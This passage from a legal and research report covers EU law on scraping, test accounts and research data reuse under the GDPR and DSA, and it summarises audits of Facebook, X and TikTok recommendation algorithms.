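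A platform may be able to restrict data more freely by contract if it has no database right. Ryanair sued a price-comparison site that had collected its fares, and in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) the Court of Justice held that the EU rules protecting lawful users of databases do not apply to a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects. The owner can then restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. Article 7 might have a similar gap. It protects an exception to copyright and the database right, so a platform could argue that it does not apply to bare facts, such as view counts, which neither right covers. It would be strange if a contract could stop researchers from copying a video's view count but not the video itself, but no EU ruling seems to have settled the point.

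### Computer-misuse law

Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish people who intentionally enter a computer system without right by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. A recital says that a breach of terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. Merely giving a false name on a sign-up form should therefore not be a crime under the directive, but this sets only minimum rules, so national law can be stricter.

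Opening a public page infringes no security measure, but using someone else's password clearly does. Auditors' methods of avoiding detection fall between these two cases. The TikTok audit used home internet addresses to make its accounts realistic, but a team could also use them to get round a block on its university's network. Solving CAPTCHAs automatically is riskier still. Researchers should also keep their scrapers slow, because the directive separately covers seriously hindering a system.

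### Informing the people whose posts are scraped

Scraped pages and feeds recorded by test accounts still contain posts by real people. Under Article 14 GDPR, the research team must tell these people who it is, why it holds their data, where it got the data and what rights they have. It must do this within a reasonable period, and at most a month after obtaining the data.

A team studying 300 politicians can notify them through their offices and will usually have to, but a team with posts by 200,000 strangers can probably rely on the exception for disproportionate effort. The second team could contact people through their account names, but 200,000 identical messages would probably look like spam to the platform and the recipients.

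The team would publish a general notice instead, which is awkward for an audit because the platform can read it too. The notice could describe the project and the kinds of data without listing the test accounts or the dates of the runs.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which the board adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, cover only scraping by private entities to train generative AI. They don't apply to an NGO that audits a feed, because it isn't training a model, or to a public university, which also isn't a private entity.

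Some of the EDPB's advice is still useful, such as setting precise collection criteria, filtering out categories of data that the project doesn't need, adding timestamps, and pseudonymising data early. The EDPB also suggests leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping. That is sensible for a company that can train its model on other text, but an auditor who followed it would examine only the platforms that agreed to be examined.

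### Whether the ban on fake accounts is justified

Platforms have good reasons to ban false identities, which are used by fraudsters and people who manipulate elections. Solarova and colleagues describe how networks of inauthentic accounts helped to boost a once-marginal candidate on TikTok during Romania's 2024 election. Detection software cannot determine the intentions behind such accounts, and if research were an accepted excuse, manipulators would use it. Companies can also argue that scripted clicks distort real users' recommendations and waste advertisers' money.

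Most audits use too few test accounts to distort a platform much. One Twitter study used eight, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), and a study of X during the 2024 US election used 120, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). Those numbers are negligible on services with tens of millions of users, particularly if the accounts never post.

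Test accounts raise different concerns when they interact with people. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* describes a 2011 study in which 102 bots connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users, who did not know that the accounts were fake. In that case, the ban on fake accounts protected users as well as the company. Such studies should have ethical review, and the researchers should tell the people involved afterwards.

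Platforms still need a way to tell auditors from manipulators. Researchers cannot announce their accounts to the platform, because it could then show them a cleaner feed, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and reduced the engine's pollution during them. They could instead give a list of accounts and dates to an ethics board or a Digital Services Coordinator before they start. If the platform found the accounts, it could check the researchers' explanation against the list, which a manipulator would not have. The DSA contains no procedure for this, but a university is free to keep the list itself.

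The public interest in allowing test accounts is strong because the alternatives are weak. Vetted access had produced no data by mid-September 2026, and compliance audits are not an adequate substitute. Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They proposed that compliance auditors simulate users themselves.

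A blanket ban therefore seems too broad when the accounts are few, passive and temporary. Researchers whose accounts a platform closes might invoke Article 14(4) DSA, which requires platforms to apply their terms proportionately and with due regard to fundamental rights. Those rights include freedom of scientific research under the EU Charter. Using that freedom to defend a false identity would be a new argument, and the first team to try it would need money for lawyers.

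## Sharing and reusing research datasets: purpose limitation and consent

Researchers who spend a year collecting a dataset can usually use it to answer more than one question, and others can check their findings properly only if they can examine the data. But the people in the dataset may have agreed to only one study, and a platform or regulator may have released the data for a single project.

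Suppose a university team collected TikTok watch histories from 1,500 volunteers before a national election to find out which parties' videos the platform showed to whom. The volunteers gave explicit consent to that study and answered a survey about age, gender and vote. A year later, a second university asks for the histories to study whether late-night viewing is associated with depression. A public archive wants a copy for future researchers, and a company wants to train a video recommender on the data.

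### What the law presumes about reuse

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) GDPR, controllers must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Further processing means any use for a purpose other than the original one. It is presumed compatible when it is for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics, provided the controller has the safeguards that Article 89(1) requires.

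The mental-health study benefits from this presumption if it is genuine research. The archive may benefit too, but Recital 158 describes archiving in the public interest as the work of bodies with a legal duty to preserve records of lasting public value. That would cover a national archive but not a website where anyone can upload files. An archive without such a duty could still count as part of scientific research. The EDPB accepts this for research databases whose rules limit access to suitable projects, for instance by requiring qualified researchers and a research plan.

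The company gets no presumption for training a commercial product. Without new consent from the volunteers or a law that permits the reuse, it would have to pass the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which considers:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which the data were collected, especially the relationship between the people and the controller;
- the nature of the data, particularly whether they include special categories;
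- the possible consequences for the people concerned;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The company would almost certainly fail. Its project and the election study have only recommendations in common. The volunteers trusted a university with records that reveal their politics, and had no reason to expect a business to use those records to keep other people watching. If the company's project were real research, with published methods and results, the presumption would apply, but it would still have to deal with the volunteers' consent.

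### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known misuse of platform data also began with an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. In 2014 he used a company he had set up to offer Facebook users a personality quiz, and about 270,000 people installed the app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends too, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. He passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which wanted to profile American voters.

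Facebook said that Kogan had presented the app as a research tool and had broken its rules by passing on the data. The company learned of the transfer in 2015, demanded deletion and accepted written assurances. In March 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the app had falsely told users it would not collect identifiable information.

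The GDPR was not yet in force, but its rules address most of what went wrong. Voter profiling for a client would not have qualified for the research presumption, and the quiz-takers could not have consented for their friends. The case also shows why a recipient's assurances are weak protection, since nobody can be sure of recovering a file once others have copied it.

In the weeks after the scandal, Facebook restricted its data interfaces, which also cut off academics who had done nothing wrong. Platforms have cited the case ever since as a reason to be careful with researchers. It is a fair argument for security and enforceable limits on reuse, but Facebook's own design had let the app collect the friends' data.

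### Why compatible reuse can still be unlawful

Even if its reuse of the data satisfies purpose limitation, the mental-health team still needs a legal basis, an Article 9 exception for sensitive data, and appropriate safeguards.

Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, compatible further processing needs "no separate legal basis" from the one that allowed collection. The EDPB interprets this cautiously, saying that a controller can often keep its original basis but must check that it also suits the new use. It usually does when the basis is a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest, but often does not when the basis is consent or a legal obligation.

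In one of the EDPB's examples, a private institute collects public social-media posts to study how people write a dialect, on the basis of legitimate interest. It then wants to use the posts to develop an app that helps people spell the dialect, so that it can study how their writing improves. The institute doesn't need a compatibility test, because the app is for another research project, but it must again weigh its interests against those of the people who wrote the posts. It gives weight to the value of research for society and concludes that it may use the posts.

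The election team has less freedom to reuse its data because it asked people for permission. Its volunteers agreed to a study of election videos, and inferring whether they are depressed would exceed that consent. This is slightly perverse, since a team that collects strangers' posts without asking may find its data easier to reuse than a team that recruited volunteers. But the volunteers handed over their histories because of how the study was described to them, and that description would mean little if the university could change it afterwards.

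The EDPB allows a controller in this position to obtain new consent or find another legal basis. A public university might be able to rely on its statutory research task, together with a national law that permits research on sensitive data. It would have to tell the volunteers about the new purpose and the new basis before starting. If it had promised to use their data only with their consent, it would have to keep that promise even if it had another legal basis.

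Researchers should also check whether volunteers consented to the processing of their data or only to taking part in the study. Ethics rules often require consent to take part even when the university's legal basis for processing the data under the GDPR is its public task. The privacy notice should state which basis applies, and reuse will be easier if it was the public task.

### Passing data to another controller

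When the election team gives the histories to the second university, the transfer is further processing, because sharing was not one of the original purposes. Neither university has to carry out a compatibility test if the recipient will use the data for research. But each needs its own legal basis and, because the histories are sensitive, its own Article 9 exception. The second university may therefore be entitled to receive the histories even if the first isn't entitled to send them. National law may also add conditions for health data, which the mental-health team would be inferring.

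The election team should send only what the new study needs. The EDPB requires anonymisation before transfer if the recipient's research doesn't need data that can identify people directly or indirectly. The mental-health team has to follow individuals over time, so it would probably receive pseudonymised histories, perhaps with the time and topic of each video but not its link.

A contract should forbid the recipient to identify anyone or pass the data on. It should also preserve the volunteers' rights. If a volunteer asks the second university for her data, the university can't find her record without her code, so the contract should oblige the election team to look up the code or handle the request itself.

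The universities could instead plan the mental-health study together. They would then normally be joint controllers, even if only one of them analysed the data, and would have to agree who is responsible for what and tell the volunteers. The problem of consent would remain, because the purpose would still be new.

### Specific, broad and dynamic consent

The election team could have avoided much of this difficulty by asking for a different kind of consent at the start. Broad consent covers an area of research when the exact projects are not yet known. Dynamic consent means asking people again for each new project or stage of a project.

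| Consent | What volunteers agree to | Safeguards | Effect on the mental-health study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described study | The ordinary safeguards for research | Needs new consent or another legal basis |
| Broad | A described area of research | Detailed information about each project as it develops; where appropriate, independent oversight, access controls or an expiry date | Can go ahead if it is within the area and volunteers' reasonable expectations |
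| Dynamic | A known project, with separate requests for later ones | A reliable way to contact volunteers and record their choices; oversight where appropriate | Can use the histories of those who agree |

Asking people to consent to "scientific research" is too vague for broad consent. The EDPB gives cancer research and criminology as examples of fields that are specific enough, and it allows researchers to define the area by an expected outcome, such as better medical treatment. Consent to research on "how video recommendations affect voters' opinions" would clearly exclude a later study of depression, while "how video recommendations affect political opinions and mental health" would probably include it. Several controllers can rely on the same broad consent, so a second university reusing the dataset would not necessarily need separate consent.

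Researchers have to check each new project against the original wording and against what volunteers could reasonably expect. The EDPB recommends consulting, where possible, groups that represent the volunteers. An oversight body could also review proposals, with members including experts in the field, experts in data protection and a representative of the volunteers.

The EDPB's example of broad consent is a network of university hospitals that makes patients' records available for research in specified medical disciplines. An ethics committee approves each project, and the network describes it on a website and in a newsletter. Patients consent to the hospitals adding new treatment data for five years, after which the hospitals must ask again. Researchers have a longer, specified period in which to use the data already collected. A network of universities could run a similar scheme for watch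 histories, keeping TikTok histories from one election to compare with those from the next.

Dynamic consent gives volunteers more control but leaves researchers with less data. If 70% of the 1,500 volunteers answer the new request and 80% of those agree, the mental-health team gets 840 histories. If people with depression are less likely to answer, the study will disproportionately lose the volunteers who matter most to it. Asking may be impossible if the election team deleted all contact details to protect the volunteers.

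Combining broad consent with later requests for specific uses seems best for most audits. Broad consent could cover studies of how a platform selects political content, including repetitions of the original analysis, and researchers could ask for consent again before using the histories to study health. The EDPB expressly allows this combination.

### When a volunteer withdraws

Volunteers can withdraw their consent at any time. Work the researchers lawfully did before then remains lawful, but they must stop using the data. If they have no other legal basis for keeping the data, they must delete or anonymise them and confirm the erasure to the volunteer.

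Sharing a dataset makes it harder to act on a withdrawal of consent. Article 19 GDPR requires a controller to tell everyone who received the data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The election team can easily notify one university and one archive, but not the thousands of people who might have downloaded a public file. It therefore needs a record of every recipient.

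If 20 volunteers withdraw their data after publication, another team that tries to replicate the study by running the same code on the remaining 1,480 histories may get slightly different results. The election team should keep a list of dataset versions and the number of records in each, so that nobody mistakes differences caused by withdrawals for error or misconduct.

### How long researchers may keep the data

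The storage rule in Article 5(1)(e) normally requires controllers to delete or anonymise data once they no longer need them for their purpose. Researchers may keep data longer if they will use them solely for research, archiving or statistics. This exception can justify keeping the watch histories to verify the election study or for a foreseeable study of the next election, but not in case a company wants to buy them.

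The team must set a storage period, or criteria for deciding one, before it processes the data. The EDPB expects the team to explain how it might use the data in future projects, though the team does not need a complete research plan. The team should also consider each type of data separately. In ten years, it may need viewing times and links to check a result, but not the volunteers' bank details, which it needed only to pay them.

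Researchers should regularly review whether they still need the data and in what form. If they want to keep it substantially longer than they said, they must tell the volunteers beforehand. In an EDPB example, a research sponsor stores health data for seven years after a project, having explained that new funding could extend this period. It informs the participants before storing the data for another seven years.

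These rules apply to the archive even though its purpose is preservation. It should receive a defined collection and review what it holds. The collection should come with the original consent wording, so that later researchers can see what the volunteers agreed to.

### When pseudonymised data become anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so researchers can share them for any purpose without obtaining consent or checking that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Removing names is not enough to make data anonymous, although a coded file that is personal data for one organisation can be anonymous for another.

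The leading case arose from the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form without telling the people who wrote them. These people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, and the dispute, *EDPS v SRB*, reached the EU's highest court.

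According to the press release on the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to tell people about recipients depends on the controller's position when it collects the data, so the board had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify the people concerned. The election team likewise must tell volunteers about a planned recipient, even if it replaces their names with codes.

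The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for consultation until 30 October, explain how to judge whether data are personal data for a recipient. In one example, a hospital sends an independent research institute patient records that contain no identifying details. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying patients. If the institute worked on the hospital's instructions instead, the answer would depend on whether the records were personal data for the hospital.

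The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing a dataset:

- No Record Isolation: no record has a unique combination of values that relates to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match the data to other data about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about a person that they could not have learned from general knowledge or data about the wider population.

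A dataset that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails any of them, it may still be anonymous, but the controller has to examine whether the failure could actually lead to someone being identified.

A full watch history fails No Record Isolation because practically no two people watch the same thousand videos at the same times. It could also fail No Linkage if a volunteer has publicly liked or commented on some of the videos. The guidelines cite a 2008 paper by Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov on film ratings that Netflix had released without subscribers' names. The researchers calculated that eight ratings with approximate dates, even if two of the ratings were wrong, would single out 99% of the subscribers in the dataset.

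The second university might still argue that the histories are anonymous in its hands, especially if it received only broad topics and times. It would have to consider any extra data or help it could reasonably obtain, including help from a specialist it could hire. The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motive to identify people. A contract that forbids identification can support technical measures but does not count as a legal prohibition.

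Whether the file is personal data for the company depends on what other data the company has. If the company were TikTok, it could probably match a history to an account using a few videos and viewing times. The file would then clearly be personal data for TikTok, however carefully the university had removed the names.

The sharpest disagreement is over what happens if the recipient passes the data on. Under the EDPB's draft, data become personal even for an organisation that can't identify anyone itself, if it is reasonably likely that the organisation can transfer them to someone whose ability to identify people cannot be ruled out. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add nearly the opposite rule to the GDPR, that data do not become personal for one organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify people.

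Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* explains that the Commission's proposal would write parts of the *EDPS v SRB* judgment into the definition of personal data, and that the EDPB opposed this. The proposal would help the second university, but it would also make it easier for data to pass through several companies before reaching one that could identify the volunteers. The member states want to keep the current definition.

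### Data obtained under the Digital Services Act

The GDPR's presumption in favour of research does not remove limits in other laws. For example, vetted researchers may use data obtained under Article 40(4) of the DSA only for their approved project on systemic risks.

If the election team had obtained the watch histories from TikTok under Article 40(4), it could not have passed them on to any of the three applicants. The mental-health team could apply for its own access, because harm to mental wellbeing is a systemic risk. The archive would have difficulty qualifying, since preserving data for unknown projects is not a specific research project. The company's application would fail because it has commercial interests in the result.

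This strictness is easier to justify than it is for donated data, because people whose records a platform hands over under a reasoned request did not volunteer and may never know they are in the study. But the strictness makes replication difficult, because a second team would have to apply for the data itself, and the platform might delete the original records while the team waited.

Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, the coordinator must take account of the researchers' intended storage period and plans for destroying the data when deciding how to give access. Applicants could therefore ask for the exact dataset to remain in the secure environment until peer review is complete. They could also name a second group of researchers in the original application to repeat the analysis. It is unclear whether a coordinator would agree to this.

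A similar purpose limit applies to public data under Article 40(12). A second team can apply for the same public posts but may receive fewer if users or the platform have since deleted some.

### Data held under a platform's terms

Platforms' terms can prevent researchers from sharing data even where data protection law would allow it. For example, Meta bans exporting API records, and X limits sharing outside an organisation.

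A single dataset may fall under several sets of rules. TikTok's research terms do not govern the watch histories, because the volunteers supplied them. But if the election team used TikTok's Research API to add captions and creators' names, the terms cover that information. With the volunteers' consent, the team could give the histories to the second university and let it retrieve the captions itself. The copyright exception for data mining for research allows the team to keep copies of the videos but doesn't clearly allow it to distribute them.

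Twitter researchers long dealt with a similar restriction by publishing lists of post IDs, which others used to download the posts again. This respects users' decisions to delete posts, but it makes exact replication impossible. If a later team gets a different result, it cannot tell whether the first team made a mistake or the difference comes from posts that are no longer available.

Researchers need the original data to check an earlier finding about personalisation, because the platform may have replaced its ranking system since then. If one study finds bias towards a political party and a later study finds none, the new data alone cannot show whether the first finding was wrong or the platform has fixed the problem.

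### Secure archives

A secure archive lets researchers analyse data without receiving a copy. The EDPB describes a public agency legally tasked with making pupils' records available for research. Researchers apply with a plan, sign confidentiality agreements and work on pseudonymised records remotely. They can download only aggregated results, and they need ethical approval to use sensitive data.

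An archive of watch histories could work the same way. It would let the mental-health team run any analysis it liked, and let other researchers check the election study against the exact data it used. Withdrawals would also be easier to carry out in one archive than in copies at fifty universities.

The main drawback is cost, as the archive needs secure computers and staff to check applications and results. It also solves only the security problem and still needs the volunteers' consent or another legal basis, so researchers should name or at least describe the archive when they recruit. Data obtained under Article 40(4) could not go into such an archive unless the reasoned request allowed it.

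### Synthetic data

Researchers can also create artificial watch histories that statistically resemble the real ones. Another team can download these and test its code on them before applying to use the originals, which saves time for the archive.

Synthetic data are much less useful for checking a result, because the software that generates them can lose patterns nobody thought to preserve, especially rare ones. The election team's software might reproduce the relationship between age and political videos but lose the link between late-night viewing and sad videos. The mental-health team would then find no link, even if it was strong in the real histories.

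More realistic synthetic histories can bring back the privacy problem. The EDPB warns that someone with additional information may be able to learn something new about a particular person by querying synthetic data. Researchers therefore have to test synthetic data for anonymity, as they would any other dataset.

### Differential privacy

Even simple totals can reveal what one person watched. Suppose the election team publishes a table showing that 41 volunteers in one town watched videos from an extremist party. If one volunteer then withdraws and the corrected table shows 40, anyone who knows who withdrew can tell that this person watched the videos.

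Differential privacy limits this danger by adding random noise to results. It requires that any published result be almost as likely without a given person's data as with them. In mathematical terms, if D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, a method A is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value means more privacy. In its draft, the EDPB suggests a related way to test an inference, which is to produce the results with and without a person's records.

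A common method for counts of people is to add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the published figure will be within about 6 of the true one 95% of the time. The tables might show 44 before the withdrawal and 39 after it, or 38 and then 42. No result can be more than e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely if the volunteer watched the videos as if she didn't, so someone who thought the chances were even before seeing the tables could be at most 62% sure afterwards.

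An error of 6 hardly matters in a count of 900 volunteers, but it makes a count of 5 useless. Counts of views need far more noise than counts of people, because one person can add many views. If each volunteer can contribute up to 500 views, the same protection produces errors of up to about 3,000 views, again 95% of the time. Each additional table also weakens the protection. Ten tables at ε = 0.5 can add up to ε = 5, which raises the limit from 1.65 to about 148.

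### What happened with Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica reports, to give academics access to Facebook data without letting the company approve their findings. Facebook didn't release the main dataset until February 2020, partly because of concerns about privacy law, and by then some of the project's funders had lost patience. Facebook used differential privacy in this dataset, the largest it has given to outside researchers.

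The dataset covered about 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook, with numbers of views, clicks and shares by country, month, age group and gender. For American users, it also included the political leaning that Facebook had estimated from the pages they followed. It contained real exposure data, but only as totals with noise added. Researchers could study which age groups saw a false story, but could not follow one person's feed. The noise biased the results of standard statistical methods, so King and Georgina Evans developed methods to correct the bias.

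The data also contained a more serious error, unrelated to the noise. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures did not match a public Facebook report. Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leaning it had not estimated. By then, researchers had been using the data for more than a year.

Differential privacy protects users from researchers, but it does not let researchers check whether the platform processed the data correctly. If a platform supplies only noisy totals, someone independent, such as a regulator or a team in a secure environment, should be able to check those totals against the original records without making the records public.

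### Sharing code instead of data

Researchers can nearly always publish their analysis code, as long as they have removed any account names or passwords. Other teams can then check it for mistakes and run it on histories they have collected themselves. Running it on new histories tests whether the finding applies to other people or at another time, but doesn't establish that the original numbers were right.

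An independent checker can fill that gap by running the code on the original data and certifying the result. Cascad, a French certification agency for research code and data, does this for studies that use confidential data. If the checker acts only on the election team's instructions, it is a processor rather than a new controller, so its work can remain within the original purpose. The volunteers should still know that someone outside the team may see their data.

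For the election study, this would probably be the quickest way to answer a sceptical reviewer. The checker could confirm the published figures within the existing consent, and no second university would have to hold the histories. It would not help the mental-health team, which has a different question and would still have to ask the volunteers.

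## What audits have found, and which data made each finding possible

Some audits of personalisation only describe what a platform showed people, which requires a record of exposure. Others show that the platform's ranking, rather than users' own choices, was responsible for what people saw. For this, researchers normally have to compare the ranking with a different one. A few audits show that the ranking changed what people think or do, for which researchers also have to measure users' opinions or behaviour.

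The largest experiments so far have all involved American users and have mostly been about politics. No published audit seems to use vetted access under the DSA yet, as coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026.

### What Facebook users saw before the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta let 17 outside academics work with its researchers on a study of Facebook and Instagram during the US presidential campaign. They could draw on records of what every active adult user in the country saw. About 231 million people in the US used Facebook each month at the time.

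*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of each user's feed came from friends, pages and groups with similar politics. An internal Facebook model gave every user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and the researchers scored pages and groups by averaging their audiences' scores. In the three months before the study's experiments began, the median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

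A companion study followed 640,000 political news links among 208 million users. It compared the people who could have seen each link with those who saw it and those who clicked or reacted. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that liberal and conservative audiences became more separate at each stage. This suggests that ranking adds to the separation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because what people see also depends on how often they open the app and how far they scroll.

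### Changing the feed from inside

In one of the same team's experiments, Nyhan and colleagues recruited 23,377 Facebook users through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Posts from those sources made up 36.2% of what that group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The researchers surveyed both groups before and after the election.

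The treatment group saw less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. But the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not smaller ones. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

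Another experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarisation, political knowledge and turnout did not differ significantly from those of the control group.

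Because both experiments assigned participants at random, they are good evidence of how the changes affected people's feeds. It is easier to read too much into their null results on attitudes. Participants had used Facebook for some time before the experiments, and three months of a different feed may not undo the effects of that earlier exposure. They were also unlike typical users. For a third experiment, on reshared posts, Meta advertised to 14.6 million users and 1.3% took part. Its control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user.

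### The dispute over temporary ranking changes

While the chronological-feed experiment was running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The published study did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the feed the experiment used as its baseline.

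Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset, the noisy totals for web addresses that Facebook released through Social Science One. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% after the election on 3 November. In the experiment, untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could matter. Suppose they cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% from 3 November, for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and did not affect the chronological feed. If the chronological feed's level is 100, the ranked feed averaged 59.1, and its normal level *x* would be:

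*x* = 59.1 × 91 / (40 + 51 × 0.76) ≈ 68

On these assumptions, Facebook's usual ranked feed would contain about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, so the published figure of 41% overstated the reduction.

This estimate is only illustrative because the two studies measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted a post as untrustworthy if its source had at least two reports against it, while Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news outlets. Election misinformation may also have surged in November, in which case the emergency changes had a larger effect than 24%. The exact dates and effects of most of the changes are still not public.

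The criticism is probably less damaging to the experiment on like-minded sources, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and so received the emergency changes. It shows that a company could change its algorithm to influence research, but not that Meta made its changes for that reason. Platforms do not register changes to their algorithms the way academics register their plans in advance.

### Reordering X's feed from outside

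In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), published in *Science* the following year, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered people's X feeds without the platform's help. The 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans who used X, installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024. The extension intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model looked for political posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The server returned the reordered feed about three seconds later.

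The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. In one part, with 727 participants, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut that group's exposure to such posts by 91% compared with the control group. In the other part, with 529 participants, it moved extra hostile posts up, which increased exposure by 23%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team removed nothing from the feeds, to avoid concerns about censorship.

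Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming), so the study is better evidence that an effect exists than of its size.

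The extension worked only in desktop browsers, and the researchers excluded people whose feeds contained little politics. They also measured attitudes the day after the experiment, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted. Because they could not search all posts on X, they had to take the extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

This experiment shows that a ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's own ranking had made participants more hostile, since both groups started from X's ranking and the researchers supplied the alternative.

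### Turning X's algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examined X's own ranking. In 2023 X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people.

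Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The researchers used about 268,000 posts from each feed to compare what the same person would see with and without the ranking.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
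| Posts by news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Turning the ranking on also changed some political opinions. Among the about 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed beforehand, those who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change measurably.

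Turning the ranking off had almost no effect on opinions, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed while the ranking was on. Participants who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed afterwards.

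If this explanation is right, the null results from Facebook do not show that its ranking had no influence. One experiment turned the ranking off and the other adjusted it, but both studied people who were already using the ranked feed. The index for X also moved by about the smallest amount that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so their experiment might have missed a slightly weaker effect. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure, and might react differently to the same posts.

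Gauthier and colleagues also had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had. X could have changed its ranking during the seven weeks without the researchers knowing. The results apply to active American users in the summer of 2023, and X has since rebuilt much of its system.

### Why X's ranking favoured some accounts

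The two saved feeds show that X's ranking gave activists and conservatives more space, but not why. One possible reason is a boost for paying accounts. In the versions of the code X published in 2023, Bekavac and Mayer found that the ranking multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. If conservative activists were more likely to pay, this rule would have favoured them even though it did not depend on their politics. Neither study tested this, but a researcher could do so by adding each account's checkmark status to the saved feeds.

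The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers. The checkmark is now an input to a ranking model that X has not released, so it may raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference. To find out, an auditor would have to score matched posts with the checkmark turned on and off.

Released code can also contain mechanisms that the platform no longer uses. X's 2025 release contained three old feed systems, and Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in code that the current product never runs. An auditor who did not check which code runs could have reported these old systems and settings as features of today's feed. Such mistakes will become more likely if platforms release more code, because few people have experience auditing it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which inspected source code directly.

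### Test accounts and donated histories on TikTok

TikTok has no equivalent of these large experiments on real users, so much of the evidence comes from test accounts. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments over 27 weeks with accounts set up in Texas, New York and Georgia. They trained each account on videos favouring one party and then recorded its recommendations. The accounts watched about 394,000 videos in total.

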